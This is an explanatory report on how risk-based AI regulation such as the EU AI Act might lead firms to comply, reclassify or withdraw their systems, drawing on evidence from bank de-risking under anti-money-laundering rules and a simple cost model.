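# Unintended consequences of tiered, risk-based AI regulation

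## How tiered AI rules assign duties

Risk-based AI regulation sorts AI systems into tiers according to the harm they could do and attaches different duties to each tier. A few uses are banned. Systems in the tier just below the ban face heavy testing, documentation and oversight duties, while most systems are in the bottom tier and face almost none. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law of this type; South Korea, Canada and the US state of Colorado have their own versions. Tiers let firms and regulators focus their effort where harm is most likely or most severe. But a firm whose costs depend on its system's tier has a reason to change tiers or leave the market, and some ways of doing so deprive people of useful services or leave them facing the same risk from a system now classified in a lower tier.

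Suppose a small software company develops a CV-screening tool that scores each applicant against the job description and shows recruiters a ranked list. A supermarket chain buys it to fill vacancies in its shops. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The chain is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Neither is exempt merely because it is based outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, shows that the Act would bind a provider in Toronto if it sold the tool in the EU, or if somebody used the tool's output there.

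### The tiers of the AI Act

The tiers apply only to software that counts as an AI system, which means that it infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The CV tool qualifies, but a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience probably would not.

The top tier consists of banned practices. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The software company could not lawfully supply the supermarket chain with a feature that guessed its cashiers' moods from camera footage, except for narrow medical and safety uses.

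The next tier, high-risk systems, has the heaviest duties short of a ban. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the classification rules, sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. One is through product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess that product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is the standard example.

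*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this product route when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. A safety component must now either be meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or be something whose failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts unless its failure would be dangerous. The regulation also largely exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

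The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of uses that includes the CV tool's. Point 4(a), in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Other entries concern exam scoring, credit scoring, some biometric systems, policing and border control. Programs that might share most of their code can be classified differently depending on what they do with a CV. In the European Commission's *Employment*, a set of draft examples, a program that ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk even though the recruiters may overrule it. A program that only arranges the contents of CVs in a searchable database is on the list but is exempt under the exemption filter, a clause that lets a provider declare a listed system not high-risk. A program that helps applicants polish their own CVs is not on the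 list because the employer is not involved.

The tier below high-risk carries transparency duties. People must be told that they are talking to a machine, and companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. If the software company adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, it must give them that notice as well as meet its high-risk duties, because a system can fall under both tiers. All other systems, from spam filters to the supermarket's stock forecasting, have no duties specific to their tier. Providers and deployers of systems in any tier have a light duty to take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 amendment softened from a duty to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

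General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have separate rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model's developer must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the law initially identifies by the computing power used in training, have further safety duties. If the software company builds its CV tool on another developer's language model, that developer is responsible for the duties attached to the model, and the software company still has the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

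### What providers and deployers must do

The provider has most of the duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises the first four requirements: a continuous process for finding and managing risks, relevant and representative training and test data, technical documentation, and automatic logs. For the CV tool, the provider must check, for example, whether a model trained on ten years of past hires marks women down, and document what it did about it. The system must also come with usable instructions, allow a person to oversee it, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure.

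Many of the provider's other duties involve proving compliance. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*, the provider must run a quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that it complies, affix the CE mark also used on toys and kettles, and register the system. It must also keep the records, correct faults once the product is on sale, and show its compliance if an authority asks. For the CV tool, the software company carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor.

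The supermarket chain has a shorter list, in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must:

- use the tool according to the provider's instructions, and put competent, trained people with real authority in charge of overseeing it;
- make sure that the data it feeds in, where it controls them, are relevant and representative;
- monitor the tool, stop using it if it appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents;
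- keep the logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace.

Public bodies have to register their use as well, and they and some private deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand.

A deployer becomes the provider, and takes over the original provider's duties, if it sells a high-risk system under its own brand, substantially modifies it, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. For example, a company might license a general writing assistant and use it to rank job applicants. The original provider then has to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier can easily add that restriction to its contracts.

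The duties are backed by fines. The *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, as reproduced in EduVerse's legal database, caps them at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The higher figure applies to large firms and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A software company with a turnover of €4 million therefore risks at most €120,000 for neglecting its high-risk duties. That fine would be painful, but the cost of compliance may well affect such a firm's decision more.

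### Who decides the tier

In most cases, the provider decides which risk tier its AI system belongs to. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the provider responsible for this assessment, under the supervision of the national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale. A provider with doubts can ask that authority or a help desk in Brussels, but no official has to approve the tier before the product reaches customers.

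The assessment turns on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider therefore writes the evidence used to classify its own system. But under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot disclaim hiring uses in its terms of service while advertising the tool to recruiters. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, also warns employers that putting a person in the loop does not by itself change the tier. A provider that relies on the exemption filter must document its reasoning and register the system. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines only at the end of 2026.

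### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus left the first bans and the rules for general-purpose models where they were and moved the high-risk tier back.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
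| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but 2 December 2026 for marking the output of systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems: listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems: regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay is that the standards and authorities needed to support the rules were not ready. Companies that follow an officially recognised technical standard are legally presumed to comply, which greatly helps a firm with no legal department. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. According to the European Parliament's note, they published the first such standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation. Several national authorities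 were late too.

A transitional rule may matter as much as the new dates. If the software company lawfully puts its CV tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027, neither it nor its private customers have to meet the high-risk duties for that tool until the design changes significantly. The company can keep selling new copies of the same model. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The rule gives companies a reason to launch early and then delay redesigns, including ones that would make the product fairer.

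### How other jurisdictions draw the line

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It sets transparency duties for generative AI and has an upper tier for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields. Hiring is one of those fields, so the CV tool would be in the upper tier. A Korean company unsure of its tier can formally ask the science ministry to confirm it. The penalties are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any.

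Canada applies tiers only to its own federal government. Under the 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants to automate an administrative decision fills in a long questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Under the directive, only the department has duties, even if a company supplies the software. A bill to regulate "high-impact" systems in the private sector lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.

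Colorado has changed course the most. Its 2024 law put duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, including hiring tools. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original never took effect. The new law drops the high-risk label and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes transparency and documentation duties, and consumer rights, that apply wherever an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person. As of early December 2026, the replacement was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, subject to a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company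 xAI.

### Complying, and the alternatives

The software company can of course comply. It also has three other courses.

The company can withdraw by ending sales of the tool in the EU, refusing certain customers, blocking European users, or holding back a new version there. It can try reclassification, which means changing the tool's description, design or staffing so that it falls into a lighter tier, whether or not the risk to applicants also falls. For example, it could remove the ranking and sell the product as a CV database. That might make the product safer or only change its description, depending on how recruiters then use the database. Finally, it can try threshold gaming, which means keeping a measured quantity just below the number that triggers duties. Annex III contains no such number for CV tools, but firm size determines who may run a simplified quality management system, and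 for general-purpose models the quantity is computing power.

How often firms will do any of this in the EU is still mostly prediction. The bans and the rules for general-purpose models already apply, so firms' reactions to them can be observed. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, and most of the European evidence about them consists of surveys of what companies intend, cost estimates, industry warnings, and decisions made in preparation for a date that has already moved once. Such warnings are hard to check afterwards. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, another law firm's account, reports that many in the technology industry feared the 2024 law would make companies avoid doing business in Colorado, but the legislature replaced the law before anyone could find out. Banks, by contrast, have operated for decades under rules that make some customers more expensive to serve than others, and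 their customers have already felt the effects.

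## What anti-money-laundering rules did to access to banking

Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to notice when their customers are moving criminal money. Like the AI Act, the rules scale with risk, so a bank must check a risky customer more thoroughly than a safe one. Governments expected banks to keep their risky customers and watch them closely, but many banks closed the accounts. Ending or refusing whole classes of customers, instead of managing the risk of each, is usually called de-risking. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, a law firm's account of a US government review in 2023, lists the three groups with the most acute problems: small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments.

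### How a bank rates a customer

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the international standard. FATF cannot pass laws, but governments write its recommendations into their own, and FATF inspects the results. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes FATF's two public lists of countries that fall short. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their weaknesses, while those on the black list have done too little and are not cooperating. A grey listing does not itself restrict any payment.

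The main anti-money-laundering law in the United States is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that administers it, a bank's programme must include internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. A 2016 rule added customer due diligence, which means finding out who a customer is and what the account is for.

Suppose a company that sends migrants' earnings to Somalia applies for an account. The bank verifies the company's identity, finds out who owns or controls it, and asks what payments to expect. It then rates the company's risk based on its line of business, the countries it deals with and the services it wants. The rating determines how much more the bank has to do.

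| Rating | Example | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Low (simplified checks) | A pensioner's account with a small balance limit | Collects basic identity details and seldom reviews them |
| Ordinary (standard checks) | A local bakery | Verifies identity and ownership, asks about the account's purpose and monitors payments |
| High (enhanced checks) | The company sending money to Somalia | Also obtains a senior manager's approval, examines the pattern and purpose of payments, and updates its file often |

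Once the account is open, the bank compares payments with what it expected and reports suspicious ones to the authorities. A bank that fears missing one may report far too many. No official approves the bank's risk rating of the customer beforehand, but an examiner may review it years later, when the customer's actual conduct is known.

Penalties grew sharply after the 2008 financial crisis. HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion in December 2012, mainly over money laundering, and in June 2014 US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) puts total US penalties for 2014 at $15 billion. BNP Paribas had set aside $1.1 billion for its legal troubles, about an eighth of what it paid, whereas an AI provider can work out its maximum fine from its turnover.

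### Why small customers became unprofitable

Collin and his co-authors give a simple model of the bank's decision. Let R be what the bank earns from a customer in a year, S the ordinary cost of running the account, D the amount it spends on checks, and L the loss it expects from fines, litigation and damage to its reputation. L falls as D rises, because regulators are more lenient with a bank that checked carefully. The bank chooses the D that minimizes D + L, and keeps the customer only if R is greater than S + D + L. When a regulator or FATF signals that a type of customer is risky, L rises at every level of checking. The bank spends more on checks, its total cost rises, and some customers who were profitable become unprofitable.

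Enhanced checks can make a bank's client unprofitable. One British bank told researchers working for the UK's financial regulator that a correspondent account, which is an account held for another bank, typically cost no more than £2,400 a year to maintain. Enhanced checks could add between £7,000 and £20,000. If such a client paid £6,000 a year in fees, the bank would make £3,600 without the enhanced checks and lose at least £3,400 with them. It would need fees of £9,400 to £22,400 to break even, excluding any fines.

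Banks can raise their fees, and some did. In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) found in a survey that banks which still had access to correspondent services paid on average 35% more for them in 2019 than in 2017. But much of the cost of a relationship is fixed, so the cost per payment is highest for clients who make few payments. No plausible fee from a small client would cover a fine in the billions. A bank also has to spend money to work out which money-transfer firms are well run, and it can avoid that cost by dropping all of them. Supervisors penalised banks for keeping the wrong customers but very rarely for dropping good ones.

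### Barclays and Dahabshiil

Dahabshiil, the largest Somali money-transfer firm, relied on Barclays to move its British customers' money abroad. Somalia had almost no banks with links to the outside world, and money from relatives overseas equalled more than a quarter of its GDP. In May 2013, a few months after HSBC's settlement, Barclays told about 250 money-transfer and similar firms, including Dahabshiil, that it would close their accounts. It had reviewed the sector and tightened its conditions for these customers. Barclays said that some of these firms lacked proper checks and might unwittingly be helping launderers or terrorists, though it had not found that Dahabshiil was doing so.

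Barclays could inspect Dahabshiil's books, but it could not directly check the many people who paid in cash at Dahabshiil's counters or those who collected it in Somalia. It had to trust Dahabshiil's controls, and it might have to answer to regulators in London and Washington if those controls failed. The fees from one remittance firm must have looked small compared with HSBC's penalties.

Somali families, aid agencies and the runner Mo Farah campaigned against the closures. Barclays extended the deadline, and Dahabshiil sued, arguing under competition law that Barclays held a dominant position in banking for money-transfer firms and was abusing it. On 5 November 2013 the High Court in London found the argument serious enough for a trial and ordered Barclays to keep the account open until then. The two sides settled in April 2014, before the trial took place, and Barclays agreed to keep the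 account open until the end of September while Dahabshiil moved its business elsewhere. Dahabshiil survived, but smaller firms that could not afford a High Court action did not get this extra time.

### How widely banks withdrew

Most payments between countries pass through correspondent banks. A bank in Nairobi with no branch in the United States keeps an account with a larger bank, its correspondent, which passes on dollar payments for the Nairobi bank's customers. The Nairobi bank is therefore a customer of the correspondent, which has to rate its risk too.

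In *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, Rice and von Peter (2020) used data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, to count active correspondents. The number fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018. Nearly every country lost some, with average falls ranging from 12% in Northern America to 30% in Latin America. The number of corridors, meaning routes on which banks in one country send messages directly to banks in another, fell from 10,800 to 9,800. The number and value of payments grew over the same years, so demand was not falling. *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed*, a note from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), put the loss of correspondent links at about 25% by 2020.

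Evidence on money-transfer firms and charities is patchier and comes mostly from surveys. In a 2015 World Bank survey for the G20, 28% of the money-transfer companies that replied, and 45% of their agents, said they could no longer get banking services. Firms with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, a US campaign group, surveyed a random sample of American charities working abroad and received 305 responses. Two-thirds had trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, at 37%, and only about 6% had lost an account. Charities seem more likely to keep an account that is slow and tiresome to use than to lose it, although closures attract the lawsuits and headlines.

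### What the lost links cost

Borchert and her co-authors provide the most detailed evidence of harm. They asked 23 banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey when they had lost correspondent banks, and mapped the 23 banks' branches. They then matched exporting firms in towns where at least one branch had lost a correspondent to similar exporters, in the same country and industry, in towns where no branch had yet lost one. The final sample held 23,751 firms in 706 towns, villages and cities. The two groups' exports had moved roughly in parallel before the losses, which makes it more plausible that the losses caused the later gap.

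In the year of the loss, firms in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than matched comparison firms. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. Two years after the loss, the value of the affected firms' exports was 53% lower. These firms made up part of this by selling more at home, but their total sales fell, and within four years they employed 11.8% fewer people than the comparison firms.

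These are very large effects for a town in which perhaps one bank has lost one correspondent, and Borchert and De Haas have since revised them. Their column *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024) compares firms according to whether their own main bank lost a correspondent. The probability of exporting falls by 5.2 percentage points initially and by 19.8 after four years, when exports are 57% lower. A firm would presumably suffer more from its own bank's loss than from a loss somewhere in town, so the fall from 35.2 to 19.8 suggests that the earlier long-run figure was too high. *Broken Relationships*, the version by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, still finds significant export losses, especially among small and medium-sized firms, and finds that some firms closed altogether.

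Other researchers have studied the effects of FATF's listings, because a listing abruptly raises the regulatory risk of dealing with a country. FATF announces its decisions on a regular schedule three times a year, so the timing of a listing has little to do with other events in the country that month. Collin and his co-authors counted monthly SWIFT messages for customers' payments from 2004 to 2014 and compared each country's traffic before and after its listing, allowing for its own trend and for worldwide changes. Grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change consistently. This fits banks blocking incoming remittances and export payments better than a general loss of correspondent banks, which should have reduced payments in both directions. The researchers did not know the value of the payments, and they found only weak signs of a fall in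 trade.

Lagarda and Verastegui, economists at the Inter-American Development Bank, found the same asymmetry in financial flows. After a grey listing, banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging and developing economies, while outflows respond less strongly and less consistently. When FATF takes a country off the list, only 40–70% of the lost inflow returns. Somebody has to pay for all the checks again to restore a relationship that a bank can end with a letter.

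### How much of this the rules caused

Banks had several reasons to pull back after 2008. Profits were down, many banks were rethinking their strategy, and governments were tightening sanctions and tax rules as well as money-laundering law. Nobody has credibly measured how much each cause contributed, but the evidence rules out some explanations.

The reasons banks give for ending relationships with other banks depend on who is asked and how. In a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, about 40% of banks cited a change of business strategy. About a third had ended relationships that were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and about 22% cited compliance or reputation. Borchert and her colleagues surveyed 91 banks in 28 economies that had lost such relationships. Of these, 37% said the main reason was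 that their business did not justify the cost of extra checks, 32% blamed stricter enforcement of money-laundering law, and 3% blamed lower demand. But these banks were reporting other banks' motives, and they may have found the cost of checks easier to accept than other explanations.

Rice and von Peter tested which country characteristics went with a larger loss of correspondent banks between 2012 and 2018. Countries that FATF had repeatedly named as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more than others, though a short spell on its monitoring list had little effect. Losses were also larger in more corrupt countries and smaller in those with more growth and trade. Bank mergers explained almost nothing once the other factors were included. The number of years under US sanctions did not have the expected effect either, and some long-sanctioned countries, such as South Sudan, gained correspondents.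 The comparison covers only one period, so it cannot prove causation, and none of the measured factors explains the remaining general decline across countries.

Sanctions are still hard to separate from money-laundering rules, because the same compliance departments handle both and fear the same fines. Borchert and her colleagues show that the concentration of correspondent banking changed little from 2012 to 2014 and then rose steadily, and they link the rise to BNP Paribas's fine for sanctions violations. The fine apparently changed what banks expected from financial-crime enforcement generally, so the timing supports the view that enforcement drove the withdrawal, but it doesn't show whether sanctions or money-laundering rules were responsible.

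The US Treasury's 2023 strategy concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop risky clients. *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking* (Rosenberg, 2023) summarises the strategy and adds that profitability depends partly on the cost of compliance, which concedes most of the critics' point. Lawyers at Davis Polk accused the Treasury of playing down the government's role, since for many banks the checks and the supervisors' attention make risky accounts unprofitable. Another legal commentary, Money Laundering News' *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023), also criticises the strategy's account of the causes. Low profits and regulation are compatible explanations, because having to check a client more closely can make a previously profitable account unprofitable.

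Banks may respond to what they fear as much as to what the rules require. FATF's milder grey listing only asked governments to consider its information about a country, while the next level came with calls for enhanced checks. Collin and his co-authors found that the two reduced payments into listed countries by similar amounts. Stebunovs (2025) reports in the Federal Reserve paper *Clean Money, High Costs?* that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement.

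Some researchers doubt that the lists have much effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, re-ran earlier models that appeared to show investors fleeing listed countries. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, later work by Case-Ruchala and Nance shows that the estimates change with the choice of countries and the definition of a listing. Several older studies with annual data found no consistent effect. The newer work deserves more weight because it uses monthly or quarterly data and isolates the date of listing better, but it measures flows of money to countries, not how many accounts banks closed because of the rules.

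Tougher enforcement probably caused a substantial part of the withdrawal, especially where a client brought in little revenue and came from a country with weak controls. Some of the withdrawal was intended, since a bank that drops another bank for lacking serious checks is doing roughly what FATF wanted.

### Where the customers went, and whether crime fell

Most banks that lost a correspondent found another route for payments, usually a worse one. American and German banks made up 73% of the correspondents in Borchert and her colleagues' survey in 2013 and 60% in 2019. Banks from other countries filled only part of the gap, through longer and costlier chains of intermediaries. Complete isolation was rare. Rice and von Peter found that in 2018 the sending country's banks held deposits directly in the receiving country in at least 14% of all country pairs. In another 74%, a payment could go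 through one intermediary country, and in 6% through two. Eight destinations could not receive money even through two intermediary countries, and four Pacific islands could not send it either.

Remittances also continued. In most countries that lost correspondent banks, the cost of sending money home still fell, and recorded inflows were higher in 2018 than in 2012. But costs fell less where more correspondent banks had left, and every country where costs rose had lost some of these banks.

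Others went outside the banking system. 42% of the American charities in the 2017 survey said they sometimes carried cash when banks would not move their money. Money-transfer firms without bank accounts can use couriers or settle debts through informal brokers. No one has measured the total moved this way, because people use these channels largely to avoid records. Rice and von Peter suggest that unregulated channels may account for some of the growth in remittances, but they could not observe this.

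If dangerous payments moved into cash, de-risking protected individual banks but left everyone else no better off, or worse off. The best direct evidence on crime covers the rules as a whole, and no study has isolated the effect of closing accounts. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, compared countries before and after FATF assessed them. Detected money-laundering cases rose by 37%, but fraud, drug trafficking and human trafficking did not measurably change. Trade between countries fell by 4%, mainly in goods that launderers favour, and foreign direct investment rose by 8%. The rules therefore seem to catch launderers and may deter some suspicious trade, but it is uncertain whether they reduce crime, partly because trafficking is so hard to count.

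### Relabelling and rerouting

A bank could also keep its risky customers and rate them as safer than they were. In the best-documented example, US prosecutors said that HSBC's American arm gave Mexico its lowest risk rating from 2006 to 2009 despite ample evidence of drug money. They said it therefore failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican subsidiary. BNP Paribas's staff hid risk by leaving the names of sanctioned clients out of payment messages.

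Each of these prosecutions concerns a single bank, so they do not show how common the practice was. Evidence of relabelling is much weaker than evidence of withdrawal, partly because outsiders can count lost links but cannot see a bank's confidential ratings of its customers. Relabelling may also be less common, because a false rating gives the bank little protection. It saves the cost of enhanced checks, but if the customer turns out to be a launderer, the bank is still liable and the rating becomes evidence against it.

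Statistical evidence of rerouting is also thin. Collin and his co-authors expected more payments from grey-listed countries to pass through third countries before reaching strictly regulated ones. An early version of their test appeared to show this, but the effect disappeared once they allowed for each country's own trend, and they found no robust sign of rerouting in the other direction. The test is weak because they could see only one leg of each payment's journey in SWIFT's data. The longer payment chains that other researchers describe are real, but a longer chain may be the only one left, so its use does not show that a bank was trying to disguise where the money came from.

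### The responses of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 FATF revised its first recommendation, the basis of the risk-based approach. Checks must now be "proportionate" to risk rather than "commensurate" with it. More usefully, countries must allow and encourage simplified checks where risk is low, and supervisors must take account of what a bank has already done to reduce a risk, so that they do not push it to do more than necessary. FATF issued new guidance on financial inclusion in June 2025. It had already changed its listing criteria in October 2024 to focus on richer countries with larger financial sectors and to give the least developed countries more time.

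Britain gave customers more warning after a political dispute in 2023, when the private bank Coutts closed the account of Nigel Farage, then a broadcaster and former party leader. For contracts signed from 28 April 2026, a bank that ends an open-ended payment account must normally give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and explain its reasons specifically enough for the customer to understand them. The rules have exceptions, including for suspected serious crime. They would have given Dahabshiil about an extra month's notice and a fuller explanation, but no right to keep its account.

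US banks do not have to tell customers why they closed an account. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, says that US regulators let banks give reasons, provided that they do not reveal a report of suspicious activity, and argues for making it compulsory. President Trump's executive order of August 2025 addressed a different complaint, that banks were cutting off customers for their politics, religion or lawful line of business. It told regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a ground for supervision and to identify banks that had cut off customers in this way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, then reported that the nine largest had all maintained debanking policies. According to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026), the Consumer Financial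 Protection Bureau moved against such policies in October 2026 in response. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* points to limits on the bureau's authority, which may hinder this effort.

A ban on political discrimination does little for a money-transfer firm if checking it costs a bank more than the firm pays in fees. FinCEN's proposals come closer to addressing that problem. In April 2026 it proposed to rebuild the programme rules around effective results and give itself a larger role in supervision. Banks and others commenting on an earlier version had complained that unclear or inconsistent demands from examiners made it hard to direct their effort to where the risk was. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) reports that on 17 November FinCEN proposed a new due diligence rule that would write an existing exemption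 into the regulations. If examiners accept fewer checks on safe customers, the cost of serving those customers should fall. Davis Polk's lawyers had warned in 2023 that new priorities would make matters worse if supervisors demanded more work on them without accepting less elsewhere.

None of these measures has yet been shown to affect access. The British rules cover only new contracts, and FATF's current round of country inspections, which began in late 2025, will run for nearly six years. An earlier attempt at persuasion gives some reason for caution. FATF declared in October 2014 that dropping whole classes of customers was not in line with its standards, but banks kept cutting correspondent links for at least another six years.

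## How a firm chooses between complying, reclassifying and withdrawing

An AI provider facing high-risk duties weighs costs against earnings, much as a bank does with a risky customer, but it can also reclassify its system into a tier with lighter duties. A simple model shows which option is most profitable and what happens when an authority enforces the tiers more strictly.

### The model

Suppose a high-risk system earns its provider v a year, after ordinary running costs but before regulatory costs. The provider picks the response that leaves it with the most money.

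| Response | What the provider keeps each year |
|---|---|
| Complying | v − K − l |
| Reclassifying | v − r − qS |
| Withdrawing | 0 |

K is the cost of the higher tier's duties. A provider that tries to comply may still make a mistake, and l is its remaining exposure to fines. A provider that reclassifies pays r for the redesign. It also runs a risk q that an authority catches it and imposes a penalty S. (In the banking model, S meant the ordinary cost of running an account.)

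The provider earns v whether it complies or reclassifies, so v does not affect the choice between them. It prefers to reclassify whenever r + qS is less than K + l. Its earnings only determine whether it stays in the market.

### A worked example

The figures are invented and in thousands of euros. Three companies each sell one high-risk system. The CV-ranking tool earns 500 a year, the exam-marking tool earns 60, and the tool that ranks apprenticeship applicants earns 30. For each company, K is 50, l is 5, r is 10 and S is 300. Complying therefore costs 55. Reclassifying costs 25 if the chance of being caught is 5%, and 70 if it is 20%.

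| System | Comply | Reclassify, q = 5% | Reclassify, q = 20% | Best choice at 5% | Best choice at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV tool | 445 | 475 | 430 | Reclassify | Comply |
| Exam tool | 5 | 35 | −10 | Reclassify | Comply |
| Apprenticeship tool | −25 | 5 | −40 | Reclassify | Withdraw |

When q is 5%, all three companies reclassify. At 20%, the providers of the CV tool and the exam tool comply, but the provider of the apprenticeship tool withdraws it from the market. No level of policing could make that provider comply, because complying costs 55 and the tool earns 30. Stricter policing alone therefore turns some reclassification into withdrawal. Higher penalties have the same effect, since only the product of q and S matters. Quadrupling the penalty to 1,200 while q stays at 5% leads to the same three choices as raising q to 20%.

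The apprenticeship tool's provider also withdraws it well before the other two providers comply. It stops reclassifying once q passes about 7%, while the others continue until q reaches 15%. An authority that raised q from 5% to 10% would therefore push the smallest system off the market without making either of the others comply.

The model covers only the provider's money, so it cannot be used to judge whether losing a system is bad. If the apprenticeship tool marks down girls who want to be plumbers, applicants may be better off without it. Similarly, the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act describes recruitment software that might be profitable only if its provider did not have to stop it discriminating against women. The Commission accepted that the right not to suffer discrimination should then prevail over the lost business. It thought the duties were very unlikely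 to keep such technology out of Europe, because the EU makes up a fifth of the world market, but the size of that market matters little to a provider with few customers there.

Some redesigns do lower the risk. If the apprenticeship provider removed the ranking and sold a searchable list of applicants, the lighter tier might be the correct one, and q would be close to zero. Schools and employers would probably pay less for the list. If it earned 15 instead of 30 and the redesign cost 10, the provider would keep 5, which is better than withdrawing. Stricter policing can therefore push a provider from a cosmetic change to a genuine one, if customers still want the safer product.

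Real providers do not know q, and money is not their only concern. *Voices from the Frontline* (Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese, 2024) reports interviews with 21 companies, which viewed the planned AI Act positively overall but wanted more staff and information. Such companies might comply even when reclassifying is cheaper. However, the Act's duties did not yet apply, so the companies could approve of them without spending anything on compliance.

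### What compliance might cost

Published estimates of the cost of compliance run from about €6,000 to €400,000, a range wide enough to change every choice in the example. Both ends appear to derive from the same research. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the costs for the Commission before it proposed the law. They assumed an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks the planned requirements would involve, and priced the staff time at €32 an hour. With extra staff and purchases such as security testing, the total came to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value.

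The Commission's own figure for the provider is €6,000–7,000. The impact assessment reaches it in three steps:

- It leaves out €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because a company following normal business practice would test its product anyway.
- It assigns €7,764 for human oversight to the deployer.
- It cuts the remaining €10,780 by about a third, to allow for other work that companies would do without the law.

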